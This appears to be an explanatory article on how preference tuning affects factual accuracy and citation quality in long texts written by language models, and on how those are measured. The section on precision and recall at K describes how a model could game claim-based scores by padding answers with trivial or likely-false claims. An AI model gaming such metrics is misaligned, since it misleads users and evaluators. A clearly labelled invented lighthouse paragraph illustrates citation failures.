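# Factual accuracy and source attribution in long texts written by preference-tuned language models

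## What do preference tuning, factual accuracy and source attribution mean?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect judgments about which of two or more answers is better, from people or from models that stand in for them, and adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. Factual accuracy is the degree to which the statements in an answer are true. Source attribution is naming the work or web page that a statement is based on. All three matter when someone asks a chat model for a long text with references, such as a literature review or a market report. Readers can like such a text without checking its statements or sources, and preference tuning trains the model on what they like.

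### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining. A network processes a very large body of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

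$$P_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training raises this probability for the texts in the collection. It favors true sentences only indirectly, to the extent that people write them more often than false ones. As Srivastava and Aggarwal point out, the objective puts statistical likelihood ahead of factual correctness. A reference with a believable author and title and a real journal can be very likely text even if the cited work doesn't exist.

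*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later training stages, explains that pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text instead of answering it. Given a question, a base model may produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers gather prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which became the pattern for much later work. They used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, observe that imitation shows the model what to write but doesn't directly discourage fluent answers that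 are wrong.

Comparisons fill that gap because each one includes a worse answer as well as a better one. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. Using a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

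### The mathematics of a preference

Raters disagree. In the InstructGPT project the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore has to predict how probable it is that a rater will choose one answer over the other, and most work on preference tuning uses the Bradley-Terry model for this, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

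$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

The prompt is $x$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The numbers $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the answers' hidden scores, or rewards. The formula assumes that every answer to a prompt has such a score and that raters choose according to it, with some noise. The constant $e$ (about 2.718) raised to the power of any score is a positive number. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

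The probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The formula therefore ranks answers to the same prompt, but it sets no score above which an answer counts as good, let alone true. Even when both answers contain false claims, one is still preferred to the other.

The reward model learns an estimate of the hidden score, $r_\phi$, by making the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of the reinforcement learning that follows as:

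$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's answers. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the model differs from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

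Rafailov and colleagues then showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a known mathematical result: for any reward, the best possible model under this objective has an exact formula. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_r$ is that best model and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, and the term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible, written entirely in probabilities that the two models can supply:

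$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts with answer pairs, $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose (the winner) and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected (the loser). The ratio $\rho(y)$ compares the model in training with the reference, so a value of 2 means the model has become twice as likely to write answer $y$. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the bracket after $\sigma$ is zero and the loss for the pair is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, and the effect is strongest on pairs that the model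 currently orders wrongly.

The DPO loss has no term for factual accuracy. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Australia, where a rater may prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney to the correct one-word answer "Canberra". DPO then trains the model towards the wrong answer. Long answers add another problem, because DPO compares whole answers. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that one mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against the entire output. By the same logic, DPO reinforces a false claim in a preferred answer along with the rest of the text.

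*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer receives a score, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The average replaces the extra network that PPO uses to estimate the expected score.

GRPO trains online, on answers the model writes during training, while standard DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand. Many current pipelines combine several methods. The *OLMo-Detect* (2026) pipeline runs supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer instead of a reward model. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum2, a recent language model, chose such rewards because a program could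 unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data. A program can't check a ten-page report on the history of a drug in this way.

### Truth, faithfulness and where the facts come from

A statement can be accurate in two senses. Researchers call it factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if it agrees with a document given to the model. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report that misdates a treaty to 1921. A summary that repeats the date is faithful but not factual. If the model corrects the date, the summary becomes factual but is no longer faithful to the report. Ouyang and colleagues measured the two separately. To measure faithfulness, they counted how often a model added information missing from the supplied text in tasks such as summarization. InstructGPT did so in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started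 from. They measured factuality with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They did not claim to measure honesty, because that would require comparing a model's output with its "belief", which they saw no way to determine.

Which question applies depends on where the facts come from. A model that writes from memory has no search tool or supplied document and relies only on what it learned in training. Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested this condition in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. They switched retrieval off and asked three chat models for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. Such a model can produce a real reference, invent one, name a real paper with wrong details, or decline. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) treats these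 outcomes separately because they call for different checks.

When a model writes with search, it again has documents to draw on. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguish models that run a single query with search built in from deep research systems, which search in many steps and then write a long report with citations. When an answer cites a page, a reader can check for citation support, meaning whether the page backs the claim. Citation support is a form of faithfulness, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim is true, because the page itself may be wrong.

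### Why long answers are harder to judge

A short answer to a factual question is usually right or wrong. *BrowseComp*, a test of web search, relies on this by asking questions that are hard to research but each have one brief answer that is easy to verify. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that this approach does not work for the long reports that commercial products write, which each contain many claims. A report with sixty claims might have fifty that are true, six that are false and four that nobody can confirm or refute, so no single label describes it. Claims may also depend on context from elsewhere in the report. A checker can't assess "The second trial failed as well" without knowing which trial and which drug it refers to, so the checking system in *DeepFact* (2026) starts by reading the whole report.

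A model can raise its factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, by saying less. If an answer makes twenty claims and sixteen are supported, its precision is 80%. Cutting it to the ten safest claims, nine of them supported, raises precision to 90% but lowers the detail level, the number of supported claims, from sixteen to nine. Coverage, the share of the needed information that the answer contains, probably drops too. Ouyang and colleagues saw a small version of this on TruthfulQA. When they told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers. Such answers are better than confident falsehoods, but a model that gives them can get the same score for truth as one that knows more.

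### How a paragraph with citations can fail

The paragraph below contains one example of each failure that matters for long cited answers.

> **Illustration.** *The lighthouse, people and works in this paragraph are invented.* The lighthouse at Vessick Point opened in 1871 and is 90 metres high. Its keepers burned rapeseed oil until 1902, according to *Lamps of the Northern Shore* by Marsh and Okafor (2014). Tarrant and Quill, in *Keepers' Wages* (2009), put a head keeper's pay at twice a schoolteacher's. The harbour authority's web page on the tower dates the first electric lamp to 1931. The county flood report records that a storm put the light out for a year in 1953. Local people call the tower the Candle.

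Suppose that a checker in this invented world looks everything up.

| Failure | Where it occurs | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The height | The tower did open in 1871, but it is 31 metres high |
| Fabricated reference | *Lamps of the Northern Shore* | No such book exists |
| Corrupted reference | *Keepers' Wages* | The book exists, but Tarrant wrote it alone and it came out in 2011 |
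| Dead link | The harbour authority's page | The address returns an error |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The flood report | The report describes the storm and has nothing on the lighthouse |
| Claim with no source | The nickname | The sentence cites nothing, so the checker has nowhere to start |

A claim can be true even if its reference is bad. The keepers may well have burned rapeseed oil. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a report that gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as 35 billion dollars, which other sources confirm, but cited a page that a web archive has no record of. A claim can also be wrong when the link is good. Another report said that a British competition inquiry into Amazon closed in February 2024 and cited the official case page, which gives the closing date as 3 November.

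Fabricated references are hard to spot because each part looks right on its own. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real venues attached to titles they never published, and combinations of surnames from the right field that never appeared together on a paper. Studies also differ in how they distinguish fabricated references from corrupted ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, reports a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors, and counts it as hallucinated. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, would classify it as partial corruption because the paper exists. Ansari sorted 100 false citations from papers at a leading AI conference and found more than one kind of fault in every one, though this is less surprising given that the coding scheme assigned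 each citation a primary and a secondary fault. One such fault was a working identifier that leads to a different paper, so a reader who clicks it sees a real paper and may not check further.

Rao and colleagues call a dead link stale if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, holds a copy of the page, and hallucinated if it doesn't. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never copied is counted as hallucinated. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) check whether a working link leads to a page on the topic of the claim, and then whether that page supports the particular facts. The flood report might pass the first check because it covers the same storm, but it fails the second.

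Uncited sentences need a different procedure, because the checker must first find evidence to compare them with. *ReportBench*, one of the tests that *Autonomous Research Agents* describes, compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited ones against the open web.

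## How is the factual accuracy of a long answer measured?

Most methods for measuring the accuracy of a long answer share four steps. First, a language model splits the answer into claims. For example, the first sentence of the Vessick Point paragraph contains two claims, that the lighthouse opened in 1871 and that it is 90 metres high. Second, a search step looks for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web. Third, an LLM judge, a language model used to grade text, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Finally, a formula combines the verdicts into a score. The methods differ in what they count as a claim, where they look for evidence and how they combine the verdicts.

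### FActScore and the biography test

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known version. They asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and broke each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score of a single answer is its factual precision:

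$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathcal{C}\text{ supports }a\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of atomic facts in answer $y$, $|\mathcal{A}_y|$ is their number, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the knowledge source, in this case English Wikipedia. The bracket equals 1 if Wikipedia supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answered, so refusals are excluded. The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether Wikipedia supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that Wikipedia does not contradict itself. Biographies come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Min and colleagues warn that the method does not suit nuanced or debatable material, which would rule out a good part of many policy reports.

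Freelancers did the first checks by hand. They all listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour qualification test. They labeled every fact, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two freelancers checked the same text in 10% of cases, and they agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, a product that searches the web before answering. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

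Min and colleagues then automated the procedure. InstructGPT split the text into facts, a retrieval program fetched five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and another model received the passages and each fact with the question "True or False?". They report an error rate, the gap between the automated and human scores, of less than 2%. That figure depends on choosing the best estimator for each system. The estimator that used ChatGPT as judge missed the human score by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, 5.1 for InstructGPT and 6.8 for ChatGPT. An estimator built on LLaMA, an open model, missed by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI, 1.4 for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT.

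The error rate also compares totals, so a wrongly passed fact and a wrongly failed one cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but its totals were often further off because it erred mostly in one direction, by passing facts that Wikipedia did not support.

The published formula does not penalize short answers, so a biography with only one fact scores 100% if that fact is correct. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an optional length penalty. With the usual setting of ten, an answer with fewer than ten facts loses part of its score. Longer answers are not penalized, so a biography with twelve facts gets the same score as one with sixty at the same precision.

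### SAFE, LongFact and VeriScore

Wikipedia has little information on many of the questions people ask a chat model. In 2024 Wei and colleagues presented SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search instead. A model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and discards those irrelevant to the question. It then writes search queries for each remaining claim and judges the claim from the results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) points out that SAFE is slow and expensive because a long answer can contain hundreds of atomic facts, and each one must go through all these steps.

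Wei and colleagues also built LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics. GPT-4 wrote the questions, each about a specific concept or object, and *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) says a full answer should take at least several paragraphs. The human evidence for SAFE covers a narrower range of text than SAFE is meant to assess, because its developers evaluated it only on FActScore's biography data, according to Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) in *VERISCORE*.

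VeriScore, a metric designed by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe one event or state together with the details of time and place that identify it. FActScore and SAFE turn everything in an answer into claims, including analogies, advice and opinions, so an answer can lose points for comparing a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, which no search can confirm. VeriScore's extracting model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "he" or "the film" with a name. Each claim then serves as a Google query. The judge reads the title, snippet and link of up to ten results and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

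In a human comparison, three raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments, or 93%. They had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's prompt was written to produce, and the comparison left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money. The result is good evidence that VeriScore extracts fewer opinions than SAFE, but weaker evidence about which metric gives the more accurate score.

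Song and colleagues tested the verdicts separately. Three annotators compared 320 claims with their search results, and they agreed unanimously on 82% of the 50 claims that all three labeled. A small open model trained to replace the original judge scored 0.84 out of 1 against the human labels on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Using the small model saves considerable money, since scoring 400 of GPT-4o's answers with the original prompts had cost $1,038.

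### Precision, recall at K and F1 at K

VeriScore takes its final formula from SAFE. It combines precision with a reward for saying more:

$$P(y)=\frac{S(y)}{|C|},\qquad R_K(y)=\min\!\Big(\frac{S(y)}{K},\,1\Big),\qquad F_1@K(y)=\frac{2\,P(y)\,R_K(y)}{P(y)+R_K(y)}$$

$S(y)$, the answer's detail level, is the number of supported claims in it, and $|C|$ is the total number of claims extracted from it. $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. $F_1@K$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either of them is low. If the answer has no supported claims, the score is 0.

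Suppose $K$ is 64. Answer A makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and answer B makes 40 claims, 30 of them supported. A has higher precision, at 0.90 against 0.75. Recall at $K$ is 9/64, or 0.14, for A and 30/64, or 0.47, for B. $F_1@K$ is therefore 0.24 for A and 0.58 for B, so B ranks higher on this measure.

The size of B's lead depends on $K$, which Song and colleagues set separately for each kind of prompt, from 11 for everyday chat requests to 32 for LongFact.

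| $K$ | Answer A (9 of 10 supported) | Answer B (30 of 40 supported) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models they compare. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge, sets it to the median number of supported claims. Either way, adding a few wordy models to the comparison can raise $K$ and lower the score of a short answer that hasn't changed. Song and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and 56.0 on VeriScore, and they attribute the lower score to that version's shorter answers, which averaged about nine sentences compared with sixteen for the other.

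While an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(|C|+K)$. Adding a claim then raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than $S/(|C|+K)$. This threshold is 30/104, or 29%, for answer B and only 12% for answer A, so a model could improve either answer's score by adding claims that are more likely to be false than true. Once an answer has $K$ supported claims, another claim raises the score on average only if its chance of being supported is greater than the answer's current precision. Using VeriScore as a training reward creates both incentives.

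Recall at $K$ is also a count, and it doesn't measure coverage. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that mentions her removal from the line of succession but not how she regained her place and became queen. Every statement in it could be true, and adding thirty more facts about her household would bring recall at $K$ close to 1 without filling the gap. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that claim-based metrics score only the claims in an answer and don't check whether it includes what a good answer should contain.

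To measure coverage, someone has to write down in advance what the answer needs. Wang and colleagues use a checklist of required and optional points for each question. The checklists in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also score omissions and errors differently. A point the answer meets earns 1, a missing point earns 0, and a contradicted point earns a negative score, so a cautious answer ranks above a confident wrong one. Such checklists work only for questions with a limited set of right answers. *VeriFact* (2025), which measures recall as well as precision, removes prompts such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because nobody can compile a complete list of acceptable facts.

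### All-or-nothing grading in FACTS Grounding

If the user supplies a document, the checker can use it as the evidence and skip the search. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind with 1,719 prompts, half of them kept private so that developers can't train on them. Each prompt combines a request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. The test measures faithfulness to the document, so a model that corrects an error in it fails.

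An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. Two of the three judge models label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing evidence (a greeting, for instance), and quote the passage that supports or contradicts it. The third judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better with a different prompt. An answer's final grade is the average of the three judges' grades, because models tend to favor their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues measured that bias at 3.23% on average.

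A model can easily pass such a test by answering vaguely. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company had faced challenges. The judges therefore also decide whether an answer addresses the request at all, and an answer that all three reject counts as inaccurate. This rule lowered final scores by 1% to 5%. It penalizes only the worst cases, so an answer that covers half of what the user asked for can still get a perfect score.

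All-or-nothing grading suits a reader who would act on any sentence in a report, but it penalizes long answers. If every sentence has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a ten-sentence answer passes 82% of the time and a forty-sentence answer 45% of the time. Min and colleagues rejected all-or-nothing grading because it gives zero both to a text that is two thirds right and to one that is 10% right.

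The leaderboard's scores also depend on its judges. In the first version, the best model scored 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the task but used better judge models, and the highest score among fifteen newer systems was 74.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop is more likely due to stricter judging than to worse models, so scores from the two versions don't form a trend.

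### Harder prompts: FactBench and FACTORY

A model's factuality score depends on the prompts used to test it. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as the people in the biographies became more obscure. GPT-4o's VeriScore was 86.7 on LongFact and 56.7 on biographies, and Song and colleagues found that a model's ranking on one kind of task does not reliably predict its ranking on another.

*FactBench* (2024) has 1,000 prompts on 150 topics, drawn from real conversations with chat models and sorted into three tiers of difficulty by how many errors its checker found in various models' answers. Precision falls from the easy tier to the hard one. This is a sensible way to find hard questions, though it probably also selects some on which the web has little evidence and the checker struggles. The checker does have a third label, "undecidable", for claims that the evidence can't settle.

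Automatically collected prompts can be ambiguous or impossible to answer, and a false claim in reply to such a prompt is partly due to the prompt. FACTORY addresses this by using prompts that people have verified. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which uses both FACTORY and the hard tier of FactBench, reports that even frontier models had low factual precision on FACTORY.

### Padding and lost context

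Every claim has the same weight, so true but useless statements raise the score. If answer A from the earlier example gains ten trivial correct claims, its precision rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and its $F_1@K$ at $K=64$ almost doubles, from 0.24 to 0.45. This can happen without deliberate padding. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's splitting step turned one sentence about Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. It also extracted the claim that 3.2 is a number. VeriScore's instructions exclude many such claims, but a trivial fact that search can confirm still counts as much as a report's main finding.

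Splitting can also change what a sentence means. FActScore's method extracts "His notable film credits include The Game" without recording who "he" is. Causal statements are even harder to split. One answer in the study by Song and colleagues said that a karate title in 1968 had solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the title and the reputation separately without learning whether the title solidified the reputation. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes how the rewritten claims can all be true and yet misrepresent the answer.

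Two studies checked by hand the step that splits an answer into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) had two co-authors read 410 claims from 15 answers. They found one that misreported the original answer and 13 (3.2%) that a reader couldn't interpret without context. The answers were biographies and texts on science and geography, where sentences split easily. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) had three co-authors rate claims from several methods, including FActScore and VeriScore, without knowing which method had produced which claim, which removes one source of bias. In both studies, the raters were experts in language processing and not in the subjects of the answers. Their ratings can show that a claim matches the sentence it came from, but are weak evidence that a verdict on a medical or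 legal claim is right.

### Missing evidence

An unsupported claim may still be true. When human annotators compared VeriScore's 320 claims with the search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. For almost all the rest, the results were inconclusive. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern when they read 80 other claims from GPT-4o's answers, half of which the automatic check had marked unsupported. One claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, and a longer search found no evidence for or against the claim. Because VeriScore puts "contradicted" and "not found" in the same category, it can't distinguish a fabricated claim from a true one on an obscure subject. A specialist report will contain more true claims on obscure subjects, which will lower its score.

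Wikipedia has the same gap on a smaller scale. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. Thirty facts are too few for a precise rate, but the check shows that relying on Wikipedia alone underestimates accuracy.

Newer methods try to improve the evidence or reduce its cost. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, which reads longer passages from web pages because snippets often leave out the relevant sentence. FaStFact also skips the search for claims that a model is confident about. This saves money, but those claims are again checked only against a language model's memory.

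### Errors by the judge

A judge model can accept a false claim even when it is given the right document. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each of their three judge models and compared the verdicts with human labels on 402 answers. The table gives the results for the prompt they chose for each model.

| Judge | Inaccurate answers that it passed | Accurate answers that it failed |
|---|---|---|
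| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

Gemini's ratings matched the human labels 87% of the time, but about 87% of the answers were accurate, so a judge that passed every answer would have done about as well. These models are from 2024, and the leaderboard has since replaced them, but many published results depend on judges of that generation.

The human labels also have limits, so no judge can be expected to match them perfectly. Min and colleagues examined the cases in which two of their fact-checkers disagreed. About 70% of these disagreements came from real ambiguity, such as whether an actor who produced one music video is a producer, and 21% came from mistakes.

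Different evaluators can give the same biographies very different FActScores. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt FActScore with open models and rescored biographies that Min and colleagues had already scored with two estimators. The GPT-4 biographies received 73.1 and 59.9 from the original estimators and 50.1 from the new one. There are no human labels for these texts, so it's unclear which score is closest to the truth. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, and the correlation between old and new scores was above 0.99.

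Such a correlation is easier to reach when the models differ as much as these did, with scores from 17 to 73 points on the first estimator. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored close together, and their order reversed under the second estimator. Claim-based scores can therefore separate a weak model from a strong one, but a difference of two or three points between a model before and after preference tuning means little unless both versions were tested with the same prompts and evaluator, preferably with some human checks.

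## How are citations checked?

Metrics such as VeriScore retrieve their own evidence and don't use the sources that an answer cites. Checking the citations involves five questions, each with its own test.

| Question | Test | Can software do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look for the title or identifier in databases, or open the link | Mostly, but a person should look into references that have no match |
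| Are its details right? | Compare the authors, year and other fields with the publisher's record | Yes, if the record covers every version of the work |
| Is it on topic? | Compare the subject of the source with the subject of the claim | Yes, with a judge model |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the source and decide whether it backs the claim | Yes, but with frequent errors |
| Did the model rely on it? | Take the source away and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal workings | Only with access to the model, because the text alone doesn't show it |

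A source that doesn't exist also fails every later test, but a real source can fail one test and pass another. For example, a reference with the wrong year may still support its claim.

### Does the source exist?

The simplest test uses a DOI, a permanent code that identifies one publication. A program looks up the code and compares the record with the reference. Models often omit the DOI or get it wrong, so *MagTrace* (2026), a study of the research literature on magnetism, checks separately whether the DOI works and whether the paper exists. A real paper with a broken DOI therefore doesn't count as a fabrication.

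Without a DOI, the program has to search for the title in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It can't insist on an exact match, because real references contain typing errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) measures how similar two titles are:

$$\text{similarity}=100\cdot\frac{L-d}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of characters in the longer title, and $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one title into the other. A reference is valid if its best match reaches 85%, "sloppy" between 50% and 85%, and a phantom below 50%. For example, typing the invented title *Keepers' Wages* (14 characters) as "Keepers Wage" omits two characters, so the similarity is 86% and the reference is valid. A third mistake would lower the similarity to 79%, but three mistakes in a 100-character title would still leave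 it at 97%.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gives each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year. A reference is "confirmed" if it scores at least 80 in one of three databases and "probable" if it scores 65 to 79. The rest count as hallucinated. A reference with a perfect title, the right year and entirely wrong authors scores 80, so the rule can confirm a corrupted reference. If the year is also wrong, the score drops to 60 and the reference counts as hallucinated even though the work exists.

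To test this rule, Naser had a language model with web search look up 75 references from each group. The model judged all 75 confirmed references to be real, along with 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 the rule had labeled hallucinated. Naser's main results count only confirmed references as real, so they probably overstate how many the models invented.

References that an automated search fails to match are often real. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a first search matched 95.1% of references. Manual checks showed that most of the real references it missed were either to non-academic sources or had titles that the program had extracted badly. Better title extraction cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 1.54%, so about two thirds of the initial misses were matching failures. The rest were then searched for on Google Scholar. *Testing Our Foundations* is stricter, treating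 the 239 references that Semantic Scholar did not match only as candidates. It calls a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail and the entry contains demonstrably false details.

Crossref covers older work poorly, so *MagTrace* searches OpenAlex next. It still leaves 41 of its 589 citations unscored because their closest matches were not similar enough to accept or different enough to reject.

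Another approach can estimate how many fabricated references a body of literature contains, but can't identify them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study that compares the share of unmatched references before and after chat models came into use, and attributes only the increase to the models. Indexing gaps that stay constant over time therefore don't affect the estimate.

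Citation checkers also miss fabricated references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that missed six known fabrications, three of them because a close title match outweighed a poor or missing author match. The test contained only fabrications, so it doesn't measure how often the tool flags real references. Since the tool searches only Semantic Scholar, it would flag any real work missing from that index.

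To check a citation to a web page, the program requests the page's address. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) counts a link as valid if the server returns a success code. If the server returns 404 ("not found") or 410 ("gone"), the program looks for an archived copy in the Wayback Machine, much as Rao and colleagues do. The archive is incomplete, so an address with no copy is probably, but not certainly, invented. A success code isn't conclusive either, because some sites return one with an error message, and a page can change after the model reads it.

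### Are the details right?

Loose title matching overlooks the small changes that corrupt a reference. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes references in which a model had guessed authors' first names from their initials or paraphrased the title. To find such errors, a checker has to compare each field of the reference with the official record.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, checked the bibliographic entries that three models with web search wrote for 931 papers. They gave the models each paper's title and first author or authors, asked for a full entry, and scored nine fields. A paper can have more than one correct entry. In their initial sample, 45% of the quantum computing papers had both a preprint and a journal version, and checking against only the journal version would wrongly mark down a model that cited the preprint.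 Rao and Callison-Burch therefore collected records for each version they could find.

The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field. If errors in the nine fields were independent, only about 20% of entries would have none, so the errors must cluster in certain entries. Rao and Callison-Burch found that some entries had the wrong authors, title and venue all at once, as happens when a model substitutes another paper, while others had a single wrong field. The same references can therefore look much more accurate when scored by field than by entry.

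### Is it on topic, and does it support the claim?

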